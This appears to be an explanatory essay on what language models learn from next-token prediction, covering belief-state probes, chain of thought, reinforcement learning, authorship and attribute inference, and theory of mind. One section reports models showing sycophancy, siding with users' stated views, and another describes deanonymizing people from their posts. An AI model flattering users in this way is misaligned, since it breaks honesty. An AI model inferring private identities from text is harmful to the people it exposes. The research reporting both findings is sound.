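The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before any digits have appeared and after the sequence "1, 0". But the belief states in these two cases differ, which affects the prediction one step later. If a 0 follows "1, 0", the next digit must be 1. If the text starts with a 0, the chance that the next digit is 1 is only two-thirds. A predictor that kept only what was relevant to the next digit would do worse on the digit after that, unless it could recover the discarded information by looking back at earlier digits.

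Shai and colleagues trained a Transformer on a source with three hidden states and three tokens, then fitted a linear probe from its internal activity to the correct belief states. Those belief states form a fractal, and the probe recovered its shape. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text, the probe no longer recovered the fractal. This source is a fairly easy case, though, because its belief states closely track the next-token probabilities, which the network must produce anyway.

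A more informative example is a source that emits two random bits, then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between these states inside the network closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched those between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information about later tokens that was not needed to predict the next one. No single layer contained the whole belief state, so the probe had to read all the layers together. This fits Teoh and colleagues' point that a Transformer does not have to collect everything in one summary.

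A network can predict text without storing beliefs in this form. Shai and colleagues cite a Transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the same source perfectly but has no linear representation of the belief states. They also did not show that their networks used the beliefs they found, and their sources had only three to five hidden states.

### From artificial sources to ordinary text

Several later experiments address these gaps. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources so that each token reflected all of them. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions of internal activity, and tracking each source separately would take 10. The network settled at about 10, although it had room for more. When the sources were not quite independent, so that tracking them separately made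 predictions worse, networks still learned the separate version early in training and only gradually corrected it. This is evidence of an inductive bias towards breaking a source into parts, which the loss alone would not explain.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, provide evidence that networks use their beliefs to make predictions. They trained a Transformer on two artificial agents that respond to each other, then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief it would have had after a different history. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to those Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. Changing the belief only halfway produced intermediate predictions. The method did not work well for every data source they tried.

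All of these sources are far simpler than language, and their hidden states come up constantly, unlike the rare street combinations that exposed the flaws in the Manhattan taxi networks. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tests a more realistic case. A language model wrote ordinary-looking documents while software pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million weights only on the resulting text. A probe on that network identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the writing model's exact probabilities and the switching rule.

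Most of this success came from recognising the traces of each direction. A second network, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 52% on the same documents, so knowing which directions are neighbours added only about six points. Because a model wrote the training text, the network predicted machine text rather than human text.

For ordinary language, nobody can write down the true hidden states, so researchers search for structures that look like beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) found 13 candidates in Google's Gemma-2-9B. In five of them, the supposed mixture of states predicted the next token better than any single component did, while none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Editing the model's activity gave less conclusive results, because edits based on random groups often worked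 as well as those based on the candidates. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

Tracking hidden states is a form of inference, and in some of these experiments networks do it accurately after training on prediction alone. But this tracking requires only one small update per token, while a proof or a long calculation requires many steps that depend on one another.

### The limit of one forward pass

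A mathematician may spend an afternoon on a calculation and then write down a single number. A language model has to predict that number in a single forward pass. If the network has 32 layers, information passes through at most that many before it affects the prediction. The network may have computed something useful while processing earlier tokens, but those computations used the same 32 layers, so a longer text allows more work in parallel but not a longer chain of steps.

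Some problems appear to need a longer chain of steps as they grow. Suppose a text describes a series of swaps among five cups and then gives their final order. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that, with limited numerical precision, a Transformer's single pass can compute only what certain fixed-depth circuits can. Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuits can track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps. A network can still learn to handle short series, or guess the answer from some regularity in how people write such puzzles.

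Chain of thought relaxes this limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. If the 32-layer network writes 200 tokens of working, a result can pass through up to 6,400 layers. For the cups, the model can write the new order after each swap, so no single prediction has to handle more than one swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that enough intermediate tokens greatly enlarge the set of problems Transformers can solve. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't show that training on human text would find them.

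Training text includes worked solutions in textbooks, forum answers and lecture notes, and predicting one well means predicting each step from the steps before it. A base model can therefore write out its reasoning if the context makes a worked solution likely. Jason Wei and colleagues showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) with PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion weights. Given eight school mathematics problems with their answers, PaLM solved about 18% of new problems. When the eight examples also included the steps, it solved about 57%. PaLM had learned this ability through prediction, but the shorter prompt did not bring it out.

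Intermediate steps can also help when the difficulty lies in the training data rather than the computation. In *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023), Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman trained Transformers on artificial data in which each sample mentioned only a few closely related quantities. When two quantities had never appeared together, the networks estimated the relation between them more accurately if they first generated the quantities linking them. Human text has a similar structure, since a page usually covers one topic and others closely related to it. A reader can connect distant topics through a series of links that writers have described separately.

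But human text often omits the steps that led to an answer. A published paper may give a result without the discarded attempts, and an exam key may list only the answers. When a question appears in text like this, the best prediction is that an answer follows immediately, even if the network could find that answer only by writing out the steps.

### How the prediction objective affects accuracy

If a network's calculation doesn't clearly favor one answer, its training on what people usually write will influence the result. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by asking GPT-4 to decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable piece of English and only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

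Bayes' rule predicts this pattern for an unreliable decoder. Suppose the letters favour the correct word by 10 to 1, but a different word is 100 times as common in that context. The best guess is then the common word, by 10 to 1. A decoder that carried out the shift without mistakes would have overwhelming evidence from the letters and could ignore how common the words were. So the effect shows that GPT-4 uses the procedure unreliably enough for word frequencies to matter, not that it cannot use the procedure.

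Performance depended on how common the task was as well as how common the answer was. GPT-4 did much better with the 13-place shift cipher, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts that are no harder. McCoy and colleagues had predicted such effects by asking what problem training had adapted the models to solve.

GPT-4 is a post-trained model, so these figures don't measure a pure predictor, but they suggest that the effects of prediction training persist through post-training. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer or the task was probable.

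### The path-star problem

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, 2024) describes a more basic failure, using a puzzle that is easy for people. The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central point. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the central point and one path's endpoint, and has to write out that path.

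For example, the paths might be 5–2–7–3, 5–9–4–6 and 5–1–8–0, with the centre at 5 and the goal at 6. The answer is 5, 9, 4, 6. The only hard step is choosing 9 over 2 and 1, which requires tracing the path back from the goal. After that, each point leads to only one new point.

In next-token training, the network sees the correct earlier tokens at every position. When it has to predict 4, it can already see 9, so it can find 4 by looking up what 9 connects to. This shortcut soon removes the loss on every point after the first, and those positions then stop training the network to trace back from the goal. Only the choice of path is left to improve. Choosing correctly requires several steps that reduce the loss little or not at all until all of them work, much like the parity tasks with many relevant bits. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks never learned to choose correctly. When they had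 to write the answer themselves, they picked a path at random and followed it correctly, so with three paths they would succeed a third of the time.

The networks had the capacity for the task. They learned to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, where every step is a simple lookup. Some also learned the original version when the researchers hid the earlier answer tokens during training, which made the shortcut impossible. A perfect next-token predictor would also choose the right path. The networks failed because gradient descent found an easy way to predict most of the tokens instead of a method for choosing the path. Turner warned about this kind of gap between the loss a network is trained on and the algorithm it learns.

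It is less clear how far this applies to human text. Arvid Frydenlund reported in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that networks can learn the task with ordinary next-token training if the researcher changes how the problem is presented, for example by including the same graph with different goals. People also sometimes write down the search as well as its result. But much writing resembles the puzzle. For example, a proof often opens with a choice that makes sense only given how the proof ends.

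### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to fail on long outputs. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 tokens and about 0.004% over 1,000. This problem arises only when the model continues its own text, whereas the one Bachmann and Nagarajan describe arises during training.

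The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of making a correct answer wrong and a 10% chance of correcting a wrong one. Then about 91% of answers are correct after 100 tokens, and that share stays about the same for longer answers. Errors may also cluster in a few hard problems. If a model makes no errors in 98% of its answers and gets half the tokens wrong in the other 2%, its average error rate is still 1%, but 98% of its 100-token answers are correct.

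A pure predictor's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. A mistake in the text is evidence that the writer is careless or confused, so a model that infers the kind of writer from the context should predict more mistakes. Human text also contains corrections, but a finished text usually shows only some of those its writer made. A base model is therefore more likely to recover from an error when the passage looks like one whose writer would notice it.

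Some base models do write corrections. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning, sometimes stopped to reconsider its working. DeepSeek had presented such behaviour as a striking result of applying reinforcement learning to that model.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

The largest recent gains in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Yang Yue and colleagues asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) whether this training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.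 This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With many attempts, often hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. This can happen when training concentrates a model on the methods it already used most. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256. If training makes that model solve most problems every time but stop trying the unusual approaches that a few problems need, extra attempts won't help it solve those few. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning already appeared, though rarely, in the base models' output.

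*Reasoning with Sampling* (Aayush Karan and Yilun Du, 2025) improved a base model's answers without further training or any checks on the answers. The method favours complete answers that the base model already rates as probable, by raising each answer's probability to a power. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Computing this exactly is impractical, so the software repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and usually keeps the more probable version. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, the results came close to those of reinforcement learning and sometimes exceeded them. The method generates several times as much text, but its improvement comes entirely from probabilities that the base model already had.

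Critics object that pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. In one common mathematics test, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed counting a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct, and found that on this measure the trained models kept their advantage over the base models even when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so guessing doesn't explain all of the base models' successes.

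Other critics think the reinforcement learning in these comparisons was too brief. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. But their starting model had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show what a base model lacked.

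Part of the dispute is about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will produce it more than a third of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it would almost certainly not produce the whole solution in a pass@k test with a few hundred attempts, so the solution would be counted as new.

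Many of these experiments also start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, which are not pure predictors, because Alibaba trained them partly on text written by its own post-trained models. A Qwen2.5 base model that solves a problem after many attempts may be drawing on solutions that an earlier reinforcement-trained model wrote. PaLM's result on school mathematics is better evidence of what a model can learn from human text, but the problems were much easier.

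## What would a predictor know about the people who wrote the text?

Information about the writer can lower a predictor's loss on every page, whereas solving a detective story lowers it on little more than the culprit's name. Education affects vocabulary and spelling. Beliefs affect which claims a person will make next, and mood and aims affect whether a complaint turns into a joke or a threat. Writers seldom state these things, but most of them change little over the course of a text, so a predictor that infers them early can use them for the rest of it.

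### How evidence about a writer accumulates

Suppose a text comes from one of two types of writer, A or B. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A after n tokens are

odds = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is the probability that a type A writer would use token i, given the text before it, divided by the same probability for a type B writer. Suppose the writer is type A, the prior odds are even, and each token multiplies the odds of type A by 1.05 on average. Almost every token is weak evidence on its own, and some will favour B, but the odds of type A compound as the text gets longer.

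| Tokens read | Odds in favour of the right type | Probability of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 50 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 100 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |
| 200 | 17,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

Real tokens often repeat the same evidence. A writer who has mentioned a tram once will probably mention it again, so the second mention is weaker evidence of where they live. If only one token in ten brought new evidence of this strength, the odds after 100 tokens would be just 1.6 to 1.

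The reduction in loss can still be large. If the two types differ through small preferences at every token, a predictor that always treated them as equally likely would have a loss about 0.018 bits per token higher than one that knew the type, or 18 bits over 1,000 tokens. For a predictor that updates by Bayes' rule, the difference is at most 1 bit over a text of any length, because it always gives the text at least half the probability that a predictor that knew the type would. Inferring the type therefore reduces the loss by at least 17 bits over 1,000 tokens. Per token, that is over 300 times the reduction from the rare fact in the earlier table of invented figures.

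The online essay *Truesight* goes further and argues that the writer's identity is the strongest predictor of the next token. This is probably not true of most tokens. After "She poured herself a cup of", the preceding words rule out nearly the whole vocabulary, and knowing the writer only shifts the odds between tea and coffee.

### Andreas's claim

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argues that current language models, while predicting text, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people in the text. He also argues that these representations influence the predictions in the same way that a writer's beliefs and intentions influence the writing. He does not claim that the models are human-like in general.

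The argument from hidden causes also applies to people's minds. People's beliefs and desires shape what they intend to communicate, and they choose their words to communicate it. If someone begins a sentence by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, they probably hold a false and very unusual belief. To predict the rest, a model needs some idea of what else such a person would believe.

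Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that one author believed, with no label for the author's type. He trained an LSTM on prediction alone, and a linear probe then identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's activity at the fifth statement. This is about as good as possible, because if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes both has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five statements from a single set, and even an ideal reader would be right 97.9% of the time.

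The network also used this information. When Andreas started it from the average internal state for one type of author, 89% of its output was consistent with that type.

Real reviews have a similar structure, because reviewers disagree but each review usually expresses one attitude. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained an LSTM only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. They did not give it the star ratings, but one of its 4,096 units indicated whether a review was positive or negative with about 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

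His evidence about goals comes from GPT-3, which was also a base model. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of GPT-3's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so GPT-3 must have adjusted its answers to the kind of writer the prompt suggested. Even with the Professor Smith prompt, though, 42% of its answers were not truthful.

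Andreas cautions that the experiments found representations of narrow things, such as one reviewer's attitude, but none of a person's beliefs and desires as a whole. Training data doesn't label a writer's beliefs, so a network can learn a representation that mixes them up with something else. Working out which words would achieve a writer's goal may also take more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. He gives an example of text that doesn't fit any consistent set of beliefs, in which a post-trained version of GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she had always made it for them.

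### Estimating a chess player's skill

Chess provides a cleaner test because websites rate each player's strength. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained Transformers only to predict the next character in records of 16 million games people played online. The networks received the moves but not the ratings.

Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using the network's activity in the middle of the game. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on an untrained network, so part of the signal was available before the network had learned anything.

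He then edited the network's activity in the direction associated with greater skill. In normal games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, this raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Editing it in the opposite direction cut the win rate to 11.9%. But in games that began with 20 random moves, the edit towards greater skill raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like weak play, so the network predicted more weak moves until the edit changed its estimate of the players' skill.

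### Personal attributes in ordinary posts

People also reveal things without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. A base model can use this clue without naming the city, by giving more probability to "tram" later in the text.

Staab and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer up to eight attributes of each person. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, with accuracy ranging from 98% for sex to 62.5% for income. Its accuracy for location was 86%, and fell to about 55% after software removed every place name, organisation and date it could detect but left regional slang and other indirect clues.

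GPT-4 is a post-trained model, and the researchers judged its answers against labels they had assigned by reading the comments themselves. They chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details, and counted only labels they were fairly sure of. The result shows that GPT-4 draws much the same conclusions as a careful reader, but it doesn't show how much a typical post reveals. Another test used labels from an existing competition. Given 100 tweets by one author, GPT-4 identified the author's gender 90% of the time. The competition's best specialised program had reached 82% on a different sample.

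Models also represent such attributes when nobody asks about them. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes how Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's characteristics from the internal activity of a post-trained chat model. The probes were right 80% of the time on average in real conversations, and their accuracy improved as the conversations went on, as we would expect if evidence about the user accumulates token by token.

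### Identifying individual authors

Identifying a person takes more evidence than identifying a trait. Choosing one person from a million equally likely candidates requires about 20 bits. If each token is 5% more probable given the right person than given any other candidate, it provides about 0.07 bits, and the right person becomes as likely as all the others combined after roughly 280 tokens. It would take more tokens if some of the others write about the same subjects in a similar style.

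Some recent systems have identified people from text that doesn't name them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users from edited summaries of their posts, and that 90% of the names it gave were right. All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. The agent used post-trained models and could search the web, so its success depended on much more than next-token prediction.

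*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses a language model's predictions more directly, judging whether two texts share an author from the probabilities the model gives to their tokens rather than from its answers to questions. Accuracy improved consistently with model size, which suggests that larger models capture more of what distinguishes one writer's style from another's. But post-trained models also produce token probabilities, so the method doesn't by itself isolate what prediction training contributes.

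The most striking claims about a base model are anecdotal. Users of GPT-4's base version reported that it attributed a 300-word comment to the essayist Gwern Branwen with 92% confidence. But Branwen has published a great deal online, and few people write detailed comments on his subjects, so the topic alone may have ruled out almost everyone else.

Language models do much worse on some other texts. *The Federalist Papers* are American political essays from 1787 and 1788, some of disputed authorship. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) used language models' numerical representations of these essays and did not consistently get better results than with older statistical methods. A simpler model based on common function words such as "the" and "of" did better. *Sui Generis* (2024) tested GPT-4o, a post-trained model, on 250-word passages of Latin. GPT-4o chose the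 right author 64% of the time from 5 candidates but only 18% of the time from 22. A specialised Latin model was right 39% of the time with 22 candidates.

These results contradict the idea that language models can recognise anyone from a short sample. A large predictor may still have learned the relevant differences, since a network can use a writer's habits to predict the next word without being able to name the writer.

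### Does prediction alone make a model agree with its user?

A model that can infer what someone believes may also predict that whoever replies will agree with them. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They wrote prompts in which an invented user described themselves or their opinions and then asked a multiple-choice question. On questions about philosophy and research on language processing, their largest models chose the answer that matched the user's view over 90% of the time. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear, called sycophancy, was about as strong in models with no reinforcement learning, which the researchers described as pretrained, as in models trained with it.

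A pure predictor might plausibly do this to some extent, because people often talk to others who share their views. Suppose that two people always agree in 30% of conversations and agree half the time in the rest. They would then agree 65% of the time overall. For that rate to reach 90%, the conversations where they always agree would have to make up 80% of the total. So an accurate predictor would need very strong evidence from the text or its training data to expect as much agreement as Perez and colleagues found.

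A later replication on other models did not find sycophancy in base models. According to *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, two of OpenAI's base models agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, barely more than chance. The base version of GPT-4, tested later on 1,000 questions, agreed with the user 56.7% of the time. Two of OpenAI's post-trained models did show sycophancy.

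The results may conflict because Anthropic's models without reinforcement learning were not pure predictors. The company had sometimes trained models to behave as though their prompt always contained examples of a polite, helpful assistant, and it may have done so here. The training data or the evaluation could also have differed. In any case, the OpenAI results show that training on human text does not always produce strong sycophancy.

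### Theory of mind

Stories often depend on someone being wrong. If a character leaves her keys in a drawer and her brother moves them while she is out, she may open the drawer in the next sentence. Predicting that requires keeping track of what she believes as well as where the keys are. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and they test it in children with stories like this one.

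In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, solved about 90% of such false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman soon showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that small changes to the tasks could make it fail. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Since she can't see inside, she should think it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the label. It made similar mistakes when Sam could not read or had filled the bag herself.

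A predictor could get the standard version right by learning that people in such stories believe labels. Ullman argued that failures on simple variations should therefore count for more than a high average score. Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used stricter tests. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly about the false belief, about three similar situations where the character's belief was true, and about reversed versions of all four. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. Older models, including the base model GPT-2, passed none, though GPT-2 may have failed because it was small.

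*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, compared post-trained models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded the human participants on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising when a speaker had unintentionally offended someone. Follow-up tests showed that GPT-4 could usually identify the more likely explanation but tended not to commit to it, possibly because of its post-training.

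Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues later examined why models fail with transparent containers. They changed the stories one detail at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This failure is partly a gap in knowledge about seeing, and a model with that gap could still reason correctly about beliefs once the story made clear what the character had seen. Nguyen concludes that language models match people on some tasks but that their theory of mind is still limited and unreliable, since most of them do much worse than people on harder tests written for language models.

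Wentao Zhu and colleagues used probes to read from models' internal activity what a character in a story believed, and editing that activity changed the models' answers about false beliefs. But they used post-trained models. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes did better on larger and fine-tuned models. Probes worked well even on the 70-million-weight Pythia base model when detecting what an all-knowing observer would believe, but that is the same as what is true in the story. Representing someone's mistaken belief requires keeping it separate from the truth, and there is still little evidence that pure predictors do this.

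### Predicting survey answers

Researchers have also asked whether models can predict how particular kinds of people answer questions. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a base model, short first-person descriptions based on real participants in American election surveys. They compared the vote it predicted with the vote each person reported. The correlation was at least 0.90 for each of the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, although GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election.

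The descriptions included party affiliation and political ideology, which largely determine how most Americans vote. GPT-3 did much worse at predicting the votes of independents who leaned towards neither party, which would have required a better understanding of the individual.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues studied a broader range of opinions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). When the prompt didn't describe the respondent, the base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while post-trained models' answers were closer to those of educated liberals. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group made its answers only modestly more like that group's.

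Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, such as how much reading a message would change people's opinions. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and were about as accurate for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. However, these were average effects over many people, and GPT-4 also had training beyond next-token prediction.

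### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 participants made 10 million choices. The training task was still next-token prediction, but only the participants' choices counted towards the loss.

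| Model | Average loss per choice (bits) | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.63 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.81 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B before the extra training | 0.84 | 56% |

In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for these tasks and fitted to data from them. The original Llama is more informative about ordinary text prediction, and it did almost as well on average as those specialised models. But it had access to each participant's earlier choices, and people are often fairly consistent, so some of its success could come from continuing a pattern without any understanding of the person.

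Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur's accuracy doesn't make it a model of the human mind. They found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people typically manage about seven, and would give reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found that Centaur still predicted choices well in some tasks when they replaced the instructions with misleading ones. A human participant's choices would depend on the instructions, so Centaur must have relied on other regularities in the records.

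Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole experimental sessions, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Generating a session is a harder test than predicting the next choice in a real one, where each prediction is based on what the person actually did. Centaur can therefore predict choices better than existing psychological theories and still be a poor substitute for a participant.

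### What text leaves out

All of these methods depend on what people write, and much of human life is never written down. Much of what people know about riding a bicycle or comforting a friend is hard to put into words, and families rarely write down routines that everyone at home already knows. A predictor also can't distinguish between two people who would always write the same text, just as it can't distinguish our world from its mirror image.

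Some people also write far more than others. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of that group's tweets. Prediction loss is an average over tokens, so someone who writes a hundred times as much as another person has a hundred times as much influence on it. Santurkar and colleagues found that models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including widowed people and those over 65. A predictor may also learn less about people who write little because it has fewer examples of how their traits show up in their writing.

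What people write can also differ from what they do. More people tell interviewers that they voted than vote. A model trained on survey responses should predict the claim, just as it should predict a misread temperature. To predict whether people voted, it would need other evidence, such as official turnout figures or research comparing survey answers with voting records. Some of this evidence appears in text, so a good predictor could learn that some people falsely claim to have voted. But it would have trouble identifying them unless the text contained other clues.

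### Knowing about people and sharing their values

A predictor could learn a lot about people without caring about them or wanting what they want. Training rewards it equally for predicting a cruel writer and a kind one, and human text contains both. The network that Andreas trained on the artificial encyclopedia wrote articles that fitted each type of author about a third of the time, so it represented all three sets of beliefs without consistently holding any of them. Changing one unit in Radford and colleagues' network switched its writing from praise to complaint. A predictor can also predict a person's errors without sharing them, and it can write convincingly as a character with goals without necessarily having those goals.

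Feelings are harder to assess. After a few paragraphs by someone in mourning, a good predictor will give high probability to certain memories, regrets and turns of phrase. Its loss depends only on the probabilities it gives to the words that actually follow, so a low loss is no evidence of whether anything inside it resembles grief. We can't tell from samples of its writing either, because an accurate predictor would describe grief as people do whether or not it felt any.

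## Can a predictor become more capable than the people it learns from?

A network that learns to reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge might still become more capable than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and can be much harder.

### Predicting a text and writing it

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text may take far more ability than writing it. His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone writing a line can choose 6,841 and 7,919, multiply them, and put the product, 54,173,879, first. Someone predicting the line sees the product and has to find the factors, which would take 881 divisions if they tried the primes in order. If the primes had several hundred digits, a computer could still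 multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to predict such lines for large primes.

Predicting ordinary text can be harder than writing it. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, but someone predicting the results section of their paper has to foresee the outcome. News reports likewise describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

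Human error is another case, because people make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular person's mistakes requires knowing a good deal about them. Yudkowsky imagines the predictor as an actress playing that person. She guesses which errors the person would make and includes them in her performance, but this doesn't make her as error-prone as the person she plays.

In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, someone asked to make up words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted online, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability, for a loss of only 2.3 bits on that word. Predicting the word that well would require an extremely detailed model of the speaker, even though saying it took no special ability.

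Yudkowsky concludes that predicting internet text is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans do. He compares this with predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which people don't do by behaving like flint.

### What the argument establishes

A critic in the same discussion agreed that text prediction doesn't limit a system to human intelligence, but rejected the comparison with being a human. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly is just as open-ended. For example, the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson had to predict data from a huge number of particle collisions. The critic concluded that people and language models differ in the data they predict, how they process it, and the limits on their resources, but not in the difficulty of the task.

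This objection draws on active inference, a neuroscience theory that organisms predict their sensory inputs and act to make those predictions come true. Jan Kulveit argues in *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models largely fit this theory, except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results.

The critic also doubted that imagining perfect prediction tells us much about real systems. Imagining a mind that could predict lottery numbers teaches us little about the people who try. A predictor with limited resources would do better to give "mongo" a tiny probability and use its capacity elsewhere. Random errors may be impossible to predict, and the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty process that produced it. In that case, the actress would make the mistake in much the same way as the person she plays.

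Yudkowsky replied that he was comparing the network's task with actual human ability, and that being human is not enough to do the task. He agreed that text prediction is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve. He was answering people who think that nothing about training on human text would lead a system to learn abilities that humans lack. The critic agreed that those people are wrong but still thought the comparison was a bad argument against them.

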